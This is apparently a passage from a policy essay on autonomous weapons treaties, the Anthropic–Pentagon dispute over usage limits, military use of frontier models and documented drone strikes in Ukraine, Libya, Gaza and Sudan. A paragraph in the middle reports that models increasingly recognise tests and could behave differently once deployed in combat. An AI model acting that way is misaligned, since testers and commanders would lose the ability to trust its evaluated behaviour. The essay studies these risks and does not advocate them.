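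Other NATO members would face a further difficulty if the United States stayed outside a treaty on autonomous weapons, because their forces plan to fight alongside American ones. The cluster munition convention lets its parties take part in joint operations with states that have not joined. Campaigners have criticised that clause as a loophole, but France and Germany would be unlikely to join the new treaty without a similar clause.

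Nobody has yet started such a process. In *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that the most committed states are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it remains blocked. He thinks they will first wait for the results of the 2027 and 2028 talks. That seems right. The earlier cases suggest that a state would then have to offer a date, a venue and money, as Canada and Norway each did when the CCW fell short. Austria is the natural candidate, since it has led the resolutions since 2023.

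A treaty written this way would probably be stronger than anything states could agree on in Geneva, since the drafters could restore the rule on predictability and perhaps ban weapons that target people. But it would bind fewer of the armies most likely to use the weapons, so in the short run it would be a poor choice for a country worried mainly about Russian or American practice. It would be much better for a country worried about weapons spreading through its own region, because neighbours could accept the same limits and stop selling the weapons to one another.

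### Making cooperation on frontier AI conditional

The majority could also refuse to endorse summit declarations, share test results or back new AI bodies until the military powers accept negotiations on weapons. None of the governments leading the campaign is an obvious sponsor for this approach. Austria's 2025 resolution says that work on military AI and on autonomous weapons should be complementary, but it sets no such condition. That same year, Costa Rica helped set up the UN's civilian AI bodies without asking for anything on weapons in return.

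The closest precedent is in nuclear diplomacy. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states gave up the right to nuclear weapons in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. When the nuclear powers wanted to extend the treaty indefinitely in 1995, Egypt and other Arab states held back until the nuclear powers accepted a resolution supporting a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Thirty years later the General Assembly was still voting to urge states to create that zone, with Israel and the United States voting against.

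That bargain had a chance because the nuclear powers badly wanted something that only the other states could give. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty have less to offer. The United States has already declined the general declaration in Paris and rejected the UN's Global Dialogue, so it would not mind if other states threatened to withhold their signatures from similar texts. Russia did not attend the Bletchley summit and was not invited to Paris. China cares more about developing countries' support on AI and might make concessions to keep it, but a different government blocked the mandate in November.

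Combining autonomous weapons and civilian AI would also make the coalition harder to hold together. Only 79 states supported the UN text on civilian AI in November 2026, fewer than half of the 163 that had voted for the weapons resolution a month earlier. European governments that want rules on autonomous weapons objected to the civilian text. A combined proposal would have a much smaller majority, and it would introduce the North–South divide that the weapons votes have so far mostly avoided.

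If poorer countries refused to cooperate until Washington accepted a weapons treaty, they would suffer much of the harm themselves. They have few laboratories for testing frontier models and rely on others to share what they find. Refusing to cooperate would cut them off from warnings they need and put very little pressure on Washington. If a new model helped someone make a biological weapon, Sierra Leone would be less able to cope with the outbreak than the United States.

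## Whether civilian and military AI can be governed separately

Summit hosts and most treaty supporters have treated frontier AI and weapons as separate subjects. This separation was easier to defend in November 2023, when OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses and Google still had its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. By September 2026 American forces were using OpenAI's ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, in the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that helps commanders find targets.

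### How the developers' limits changed

OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, about ten weeks after the Bletchley summit. Google removed its promise not to use AI for weapons on 4 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). The promise covered weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as quoted by Data Center Dynamics. Even that wording had a gap, because injuring people is not the principal purpose of a model that summarises intelligence reports.

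That July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The office was also providing generative models inside the Maven Smart System (CDAO, 2025). The contracts stayed secret until a lawsuit forced their release. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The Intercept quotes a clause under which they would also forecast the risks of coming frontier models so that the military could avoid "strategic surprise". Governments had sought the same kind of foresight at Bletchley.

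Anthropic was ahead of the other three because its Claude models already ran on classified networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special version, Claude Gov. Anthropic let them use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

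Those two bans were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the military used the model. Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitoring cannot block a response.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He accepted that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and offered to help it move to another supplier.

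In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier could have a veto. He gave the company three days to agree, threatening otherwise either to declare it a risk to the military supply chain or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

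The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels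 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely.

The lawsuits concern the government's power over its suppliers, so they will not settle whether a language model is fit to control a weapon. But both sides worried about whether people can rely on a frontier model to do what they intend, which is close to what the Bletchley participants meant by control. Anthropic feared that Claude would make lethal mistakes without human supervision, and the Pentagon feared that built-in limits would stop a model in the middle of an operation.

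### What the other developers accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as one of the company's red lines. The contract language it published has a narrower prohibition. It allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

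That clause may rule out very little, because it prohibits only what some other rule already prohibits. American diplomats have argued in Geneva that no existing international rule requires human control. The Pentagon's own directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons.

OpenAI says a later change in policy would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes from the published wording and Supreme Court precedent that this is probably wrong. OpenAI's technical protections look more useful. It runs the model only in the cloud, keeps its own safety software in place and involves security-cleared staff. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI says it can check independently whether the Pentagon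 is respecting its limits.

Google followed in April 2026 with a Pentagon deal covering "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The full terms are classified. An anonymous source cited in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* said both sides had agreed that the models should not be used for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but that Google had no veto. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* describes these limits as advisory and reports that the government can ask for changes to the safety settings. The day before the deal, more than 580 employees had urged Google's chief executive to refuse it.

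The Pentagon has also sought more compliant models. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports a request for "minimal refusal rates", though OpenAI disputes having agreed to this. There can be legitimate reasons for wanting fewer refusals. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff have good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. An army also has legitimate questions about explosives. But refusals are one of the main safeguards that developers use against misuse, and a model trained to refuse less differs somewhat from the one that civilian testers examined.

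Anthropic's refusal changed which models the Pentagon used, but the Pentagon kept using frontier models. By May 2026, eight companies had agreed to put their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use", and more than 1.3 million Pentagon staff had used GenAI.mil, the department's portal for unclassified work (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the portal in August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). In September, Emil Michael, a senior official, said that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude, that it had finished moving Maven months earlier, and that relying on a single model had been a mistake (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

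Usage limits matter even less for models that anyone can download, because users don't have to negotiate a contract with the developer. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a version of Meta's Llama for military intelligence work, although Meta's terms prohibited military use.

### From raw intelligence to a strike

American forces were using Claude in the war against Iran, according to two people quoted in *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The military confirmed that it used AI tools in the war and said that people made the final decisions, Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. That assurance is hard to assess. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, says that even basic information about the Pentagon's AI systems is often hidden from Congress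 and the public.

The general steps in a targeting decision are well known, however, and they show where a general-purpose model could be used. Suppose an army is looking for an enemy command post in a town.

1. **Gathering.** Drones, satellites and intercepted calls produce more material than analysts can go through. Narrow vision software marks vehicles in the images. A general-purpose model translates the calls and extracts names and addresses. An analyst who might have heard a joke or some hesitation in a speaker's voice now sees a line of text.
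2. **Summarising.** The model condenses 300 reports into one page. It may leave out an informant's warning that the officers moved away last week, or merge two men who have the same name. Nobody reading the page can see what is missing.
3. **Proposing targets.** The model ranks buildings by how likely each is to be the command post, and perhaps suggests a weapon. The officer no longer starts by asking where the command post is. The task has become finding something wrong with the first building on the list.
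4. **Approval.** A commander, often with a legal adviser, decides whether the building is a military objective and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. They work from a file that the model helped to write. If it also estimated how many civilians live there, one mistake can appear in two places and look like confirmation.
5. **Strike.** A pilot or drone operator may still notice children at the door and call off the attack. An autonomous weapon may leave nobody in a position to notice. Afterwards the footage goes back to the analysts, and if software wrongly labels the dead as fighters, the error becomes evidence for the next target.

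A person formally decides at the fourth step, so this still counts as decision support. But much of the judgement has already happened by then, because the model has gathered most of the information and helped judge which sources are reliable, two of the four parts of checking a target that Sari describes.

Human review becomes harder as the number of proposed targets grows. For example, a team that reviews 40 proposals a day, with ten minutes for each, has to catch four errors if one proposal in ten is wrong. If software raises the number of proposals to 400, a team of the same size has to catch 40 errors with one minute for each proposal. This happens even though the software is no less accurate and a person still approves every strike.

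The same tools could also improve decisions. A model can search for reports that contradict each other, or produce arguments against a proposed target before the commander sees it. An exhausted analyst working alone might have missed the informant's warning too. The effect depends on whether officers use the time they save to check more carefully or to strike more targets. One official told Vincent that staff must run every product through AI at least once before bringing it into the office. The official wanted them to learn a new skill, but such an order gives them no reason to learn when to ignore the AI's answer.

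### What experiments have measured

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment on how far people rely on AI, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft, in some cases with advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

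The participants were members of the public, and identifying an aircraft is much simpler than judging a file of intelligence. Trained officers may do better. The result is still a concern for the Pentagon, which has just given chatbots to more than a million people, because a short course could bring many of them to the level at which people trust the software too much. Kahn told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon should next train users against automation bias.

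*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues, tested the choices that language models make in war games. In each game, one of five models controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

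In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the experts' teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed on strategy but differed significantly in particular actions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which suggests the models were a poor guide to how real people would behave.

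These are good reasons not to let a language model run a crisis, but they are weak evidence about targeting in 2026. The models tested date from 2023 or early 2024, and language models have improved greatly since. No army is known to let one choose a country's strategy without supervision. None of the three experiments had an officer review a model's target list and counted the mistakes the officer missed, which would be the most useful thing to know. A national AI safety institute could run that experiment with invented intelligence files and retired officers, without seeing any secrets.

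The International AI Safety Report already covers related problems. The February 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, says leading systems still struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in long tasks. Some of those weaknesses may have gone since then. A potentially more lasting problem is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous tendency may go unnoticed before release. The Pentagon's directive requires testing to show that AI in a weapon performs as intended in realistic conditions, but a model that recognises a test could pass it and then behave differently in combat.

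### Weapons that need no frontier model

The evidence so far concerns headquarters staff using large models. Most autonomous weapons, including the Harpy and the SPICE-250, rely instead on software built for narrow tasks. Small drones mostly need programs to recognise shapes and stay on course.

Frontier safety tests would be of little use for assessing such software. Testers check whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or deceive the people supervising it. A munition's vision software can do none of these things. Its typical failure is to mistake a civilian truck for a military one, perhaps because of snow or an unfamiliar paint scheme, and weapons engineers know far more about that than the safety institutes do. Adding the Harpy to the Bletchley agenda would have made the diplomacy harder without bringing in much relevant expertise.

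OpenAI makes a similar argument in its own defence. It says powering a fully autonomous weapon would require "edge deployment", meaning the model runs on the weapon itself, and that its contract allows only cloud use. The company has an interest in saying so, but the engineering point is sound for a weapon that must work alone. A small drone has little power for computing, and jamming can cut its link to a data centre.

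The argument for governing civilian and military AI separately is weaker where weapons rely on general-purpose models. In 2026 the Pentagon was running a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Google withdrew from the contest in February after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. In such a system, a general-purpose model could turn a spoken order such as "search the north side of the river" into instructions for each drone, while small onboard programs fly the drones and recognise targets. If the model misinterpreted "north side", the swarm would attack in the wrong place even if the onboard software worked perfectly.

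The Geneva experts' working description covers components "operating together", so a language model directing a swarm might be part of an autonomous weapon even if it runs in a data centre hundreds of kilometres away. The technical boundary is also moving because developers keep fitting more ability into smaller models, and a general-purpose model that could not run on a drone in 2023 may be able to in a few years.

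### Which military uses belong on the frontier agenda

Civilian and military forums both leave out how civilian AI passes into military use. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) points out that the talks on the UN's Global Digital Compact largely excluded the question of how civilian AI could become a weapon, because military use was out of scope. The Geneva talks and REAIM concentrated on AI developed for the military. A commercial chatbot that an army adopts for intelligence work therefore doesn't fit well within the scope of either kind of forum.

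The kind of software is a better dividing line than whether its use is civilian or military. Frontier AI researchers have something to contribute if a military use depends on a general-purpose model and fails in ways they already study.

| Military use | On the frontier agenda on technical grounds? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising intelligence and proposing targets | Yes | The likely failures are invented or missing facts and users who trust the model too much |
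| AI agents in cyber operations | Yes | Summits already consider the same ability in the hands of criminals |
| AI agents that plan operations with little supervision | Yes | They raise the problem of control discussed at Bletchley |
| Spoken orders to a drone swarm | Partly | The language model belongs there; the onboard software does not |
| Target recognition on a munition | No | Narrow software, which weapons engineers test |
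| Automatic missile defence | No | Narrow software, often older than modern AI |

This covers only technical questions. Whether a strike is proportionate, or whether a machine should ever select a person as a target, are legal and ethical questions that a laboratory cannot answer. They would remain the responsibility of weapons negotiators even if every munition carried a frontier model.

For the first three uses, civilian safety work already addresses some of the risks. If researchers find that a commercial model invents facts in long summaries, that matters to an army using the same model. But the results do not automatically apply to a military version. Claude Gov had different restrictions and weaker monitoring than the commercial version, and the Pentagon wanted models that refuse less. Someone would have to repeat the tests on the military version, and only the developer and the army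 that bought it can currently do that.

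## Where these weapons have been used and who has been harmed

Governments in Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa have told the UN that autonomous weapons are especially dangerous for countries like theirs. Battlefield evidence only partly supports this claim. The best documented civilian deaths attributed to autonomous weapons are of three people at a petrol station in Ukraine, which is far better armed than Sierra Leone or Costa Rica, which has no army. Drones have killed many more civilians in Sudan, but nobody has shown that any of those drones selected its own target.

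Public accounts often treat drones and autonomous weapons as the same thing. Deen, for example, writes of "autonomous weapons — particularly drones" in wars from Ukraine to Africa, though most drones in those wars have pilots. The main cases involve three different kinds of system.

| Case | Kind of system | Who chose the target | Supplier | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Munition that can work with or without a pilot | Unclear | Turkey | Attacks on retreating fighters |
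| Eastern Ukraine, about 2024 | Autonomous weapon, in a test | The drones, according to a developer | Ukrainian industry | About two Russian soldiers and a truck |
| Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, July 2026 | Autonomous weapon | A person chose the petrol station, and software the object to hit | Russia, using American chips | Three civilians killed |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Decision support | Officers, from lists that software helped to make | Israel's army | Tens of thousands killed in the war; the software's share is unknown |
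| Sudan, from 2023 | Remotely piloted drones, as far as anyone has shown | Presumably the pilots | Several foreign states | At least 19 people in one weekend of 2026 |

### Libya in 2020

In 2021 several news outlets said that robots might have hunted people on their own for the first time. Their source was one paragraph in a 548-page report by the UN's panel of experts on Libya. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook, reprints the paragraph and some of the doubts about it.

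The panel was describing events in spring 2020, when forces of the UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli and drove back Khalifa Haftar's troops. It wrote that pilotless combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. A person can fly it, but its software can also recognise vehicles and people. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

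That wording does not establish that a machine chose to kill anyone. The "or" leaves open which weapon made any particular attack, and "remotely engaged" could describe a piloted strike. An army can also program a munition to work without a link to its operator and still use it with one. The Verge, in an article that Rešlová reprints, took the panel to mean that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from these weapons, but in the panel's text the phrase seems to refer to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence vehicles.

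Specialists disagreed about how much to infer. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that the panel had "heavily" implied the use of machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could work autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in the fighting, which makes it hard to attribute deaths to any one weapon.

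The manufacturer's chief executive said that an operator has to press a button and can still cancel the attack, according to EurAsian Times. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, Ismail Demir, then a senior Turkish defence official, conceded that Turkey could field such a capability but said that its armed forces' orders did not allow it. His assurance covered only Turkish soldiers, while the panel was writing about Libyan forces that Turkey had armed.

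If the story is true, the people attacked were fighters. A retreating soldier is a lawful target, but one who is wounded or surrendering is not. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the international lawyer Hitoshi Nasu doubts that image recognition could reliably spot someone who is unconscious or has internal injuries. He thinks the debate about whether a robot killed somebody distracts from the question of whether the attacks were lawful, which the panel did not address.

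The war in Libya partly supports the claim about weaker states. According to the panel, Turkish technology "turned the tide" in what had been a low-technology war, against units with no training to defend themselves. But the technology helped a weak government that was under siege in its own capital.

### Zaporizhzhia and the Russian drones

The evidence from Ukraine is much stronger. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes how Ukrainian specialists think the drone worked. An operator programmed it to fly to the station, and it could stay on course by comparing the ground below with stored images. As it approached, software trained to recognise propane tanks would pick the final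 target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and never reached a tank.

The specialists had several reasons to think nobody was steering the drones. About six flew together, and none sent a radio signal. They carried cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. One computer was unencrypted, so the specialists could read the code listing the kinds of object the software would attack.

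All of this comes from one side in the war. The Times photographed the computers in two other drones but did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Still, Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its Jetson Orin module, and a missing antenna is hard to explain if a pilot was in control. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the deaths the first documented case of an autonomous Russian drone killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) also limits the claim to deaths that Russia caused, so it does not rule out an earlier Ukrainian case.

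It is less clear how much autonomy contributed to these deaths. A person decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and a piloted drone might have killed the same people. But autonomy removed the chance for someone to steer around the building or call off the attack on seeing bystanders.

The strike may not fit the description of an autonomous weapon that governments adopted in Geneva two months later. That description excludes weapons sent against a "specific group of targets", and Russia could plausibly argue that the propane tanks at one chosen station were such a group.

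Another Russian drone, the V2U, seems to be more autonomous. Bondar (2026) concludes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia has "likely fielded" it as a fully autonomous weapon. Ukrainians who took apart V2Us intercepted in October and November 2025 found no modem or other way to communicate with an operator. The drone's software searches for vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and movement.

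Bondar also writes that in May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. The evidence that they did this without an operator is weaker than for Zaporizhzhia. V2Us intercepted that June and July still had mobile-network modems, so an operator may have redirected the group.

### The Ukrainian test

The earliest claimed killing by a fully autonomous drone in the Ukraine war was by Ukraine, the weaker side. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that a Ukrainian unit had tested ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024. The drones cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked without human approval.

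According to Glavnoe, the drones flew three to five kilometres to a chosen part of the front. "Everything that it finds in that particular area will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. Piloted drones went in afterwards, and from what they showed, the unit concluded that it had hit "a couple of soldiers and one truck". If his description is accurate, the attacking drones had no way to spare a soldier who was surrendering or a civilian who had stayed behind.

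Kokhanovskyy was not present at the test, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. He also has an interest in the subject, because he wants Ukraine to change its ban on autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal. Officials at the same press conference said the government was discussing more flexible rules with defence companies, Tom's Hardware reports.

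### Gaza and Sudan

The best-known account of AI decision support in Gaza appeared in April 2024 in +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, and relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army's Lavender program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

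On either account, people approved the strikes. Tens of thousands of Palestinians have died in the war, but nobody outside the army can say how many would have lived if analysts had compiled the lists by hand. Gaza is therefore a strong reason to want rules on decision-support systems, but a poor argument for a treaty on autonomous weapons, because none of the main proposals would cover Lavender.

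In November 2026, the UN said that drone attacks in Sudan had reportedly killed at least 19 people, including 10 children, across Darfur and North Kordofan in one weekend. A Red Crescent volunteer giving first aid at a health centre in Blue Nile State also died after a drone attack there. Deen, who quotes these reports, adds that a Sudanese official had attributed more than 150 deaths to a single drone attack. Journalists have reported that the army has Iranian and Turkish drones and that the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have Chinese-made ones, allegedly obtained through the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming the group.

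Stricter export controls on ordinary drones might have saved these people, but a ban on autonomous weapons would not have unless some of the drones were autonomous. The war in Sudan still makes part of the treaty supporters' forecast more believable, because foreign governments that send piloted drones into a poor country's civil war today could send autonomous ones later.

The lack of evidence for autonomous strikes in Sudan is also less reassuring than it seems, because few investigators can reach a village in Darfur. In Ukraine, by contrast, specialists take apart enemy drones, and foreign reporters can inspect the pieces. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone without a data link may also leave no operator logs or video, so an autonomous strike in Sudan could easily be mistaken for a piloted one.

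### How far use had spread by late 2026

Strikes by fully autonomous drones were still few. Activists told the Associated Press in November 2026 that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflicts but were not widely used. Their assessment is fairly convincing because they want a treaty and have no reason to understate the problem.

Guidance for the last part of the flight is far more common. The operator picks a target on a screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it even if jamming cuts the link. A person has chosen the target, so this is not an autonomous weapon. Bondar reports that every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, now has a basic form of this guidance. Russia launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the more expensive Lancet. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced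 drones in 2024, according to The Decoder. It was making about two million drones a year at the time.

Drones with this guidance can need few changes to become fully autonomous. The drones that struck Zaporizhzhia were Molniyas with a better computer and no antenna. In March 2025, Bondar still thought nobody had deployed "killer robots" in Ukraine, Nover reports in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. Thirteen months later, she thought Russia probably had. Meduza reports that by August 2026 Ukraine was testing its own target-selecting systems in occupied Crimea, with no reported deaths.

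The ICRC told governments in 2021 that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for short periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. The attack on the petrol station met few of those conditions.

### Whether armed groups could build them

An armed group could buy most of the parts. The Jetson Orin, an Nvidia module for civilian robots and cameras, costs several hundred dollars. Nvidia says it does not sell the module in Russia but cannot track every resale. In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence reported finding one, marked as made in March 2025, in a new Russian cruise missile. Western governments had restricted such exports years before that module was made. Bondar examined data on 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and traced more than half to companies based in the United States and less than 9% to China.

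The software and airframes are also cheap. The V2U's image recognition reportedly runs on YOLOv5, which anyone can download. Volunteers designed the first Molniya in garages, using foam and plywood, and it reportedly cost about $300.

If sanctions cannot keep these parts from Russia, export controls are unlikely to keep them from a well-funded cartel. But a cartel would need more than parts to make a working weapon. Molniya's builders had soldiers to test each version and, later, government money to mass-produce it. Someone also has to train the software on the right targets and load images of the terrain.

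There is no well-documented case of an armed group using a drone that selected its own targets. Groups in Mali, Burkina Faso and Colombia already drop explosives from piloted commercial drones, and in July 2024 one such attack killed a ten-year-old boy in Colombia's Cauca department. For now, human pilots are cheaper and more reliable for these groups. Jamming pushed Russia and Ukraine towards autonomy, and it could do the same to armed groups where governments buy jammers.

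### Whom cheap autonomy would help

Landmines support the pessimistic view. If they count as crude autonomous weapons, as the ICRC holds, poorer countries have already suffered far more from such weapons than rich ones. Industrial states made millions of mines, and governments and rebels laid them in Angola, Cambodia and Colombia, where they went on killing civilians after the fighting had moved on. The comparison with drones extends only to who ends up with a cheap weapon, because a drone's battery runs out within hours. Autonomous drones would also weaken jamming, one of the few defences a small army can afford. Jamming can stop a piloted drone, but the later V2Us had no signal to jam.

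Ukraine's supporters draw the opposite lesson, that software lets a smaller army hold off a larger one. In Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025), Bondar says drones with AI guidance often need only one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. A brigade with 900 drones could then hit at least 450 targets instead of about 100. The Decoder similarly reports hit rates rising from 10–20% to 70–80%. Defense One (2026) reports that Ukraine and its partners are also developing highly autonomous defences against Russian drones.

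These gains are large, but they don't require a machine to choose whom to kill. Most come from better guidance after a person has picked the target, which the proposed treaties would not restrict. Systems that shoot down drones aim at objects, much like the naval missile defences that treaty supporters already accept. A treaty might deny Ukraine "Terminator mode", but Kokhanovskyy himself says Ukraine never used it more widely than in one test. In that test, his ten drones hit about three targets. That is more than three drones per target, a worse rate than Bondar gives for drones whose targets a person chooses, though one unconfirmed test proves little.

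Ukraine is also unusual among weak states. It has a huge drone industry, its own battlefield data and wealthy allies, and its enemy has adopted the same technology at least as quickly. Sierra Leone would have to import both the weapons and the defences against them. Libya's government benefited because Turkey took its side, but a government without such a patron could just as easily be the target.

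African and Latin American specialists have mostly taken the pessimistic side. Thompson Chengeta, a legal scholar from southern Africa, argues that existing law is inadequate and that states need a new treaty. SEHLAC, a network of Latin American researchers and campaigners, belongs to the Stop Killer Robots coalition. The optimistic case comes mainly from Ukrainians and their advisers. Few African or Latin American scholars have made that case for their own regions, although an army fighting jihadists across the Sahel might well find it attractive.

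The pessimistic view seems more accurate for most of the states that want a treaty, because few of them have an arms industry or a dependable protector. But that view is a prediction, and so far the documented victims of autonomous drones are Ukrainian civilians and perhaps a few Russian soldiers.

### Comparing this evidence with the summits' risks

Critics of the AI summits often contrast weapons that kill people now with dangers that are only hypothetical, and they are partly right. Investigators can name the people who died in Zaporizhzhia, while nobody is known to have died in an epidemic that an AI model helped to start. The evidence on biological misuse comes mainly from tests of what models can explain and what novices can do with their help. The evidence on loss of control comes from tests and from incidents that did little harm. But criminals and state-backed hackers already use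 general-purpose models in cyberattacks.

Very few deaths have been firmly linked to the new autonomous drones. If recorded deaths decided the agenda, piloted drones and ordinary artillery would rank far above both autonomous weapons and rogue AI. Supporters of a treaty argue instead from a trend, as parts get cheaper and armies grow used to operating drones without a pilot. The Bletchley organisers did the same, pointing to models that become more capable each year.

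Past deaths are also a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose there were one chance in a thousand each year that someone would use AI to start an epidemic that killed ten million people. The average toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, even if decades passed without a death. If the chance were one in a million, the average would be ten. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and tests of AI models cannot yet settle the question.

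The comparison therefore cannot show which danger deserves more of a leader's time. It does show that autonomous weapons were not the more speculative problem, which removes one possible defence of the summits' agenda. The small number of deaths from the risks the summits covered is also not a reason to dismiss those risks.

Better evidence about the weapons would be fairly easy to collect. The UN already has a panel of experts that monitors the arms embargo on Darfur. If its members could obtain drone wreckage, they could check it for antennas, modems and onboard computers, as Ukrainian specialists do. This would show whether anyone could have been flying the drone when it struck, though not always who chose the target.
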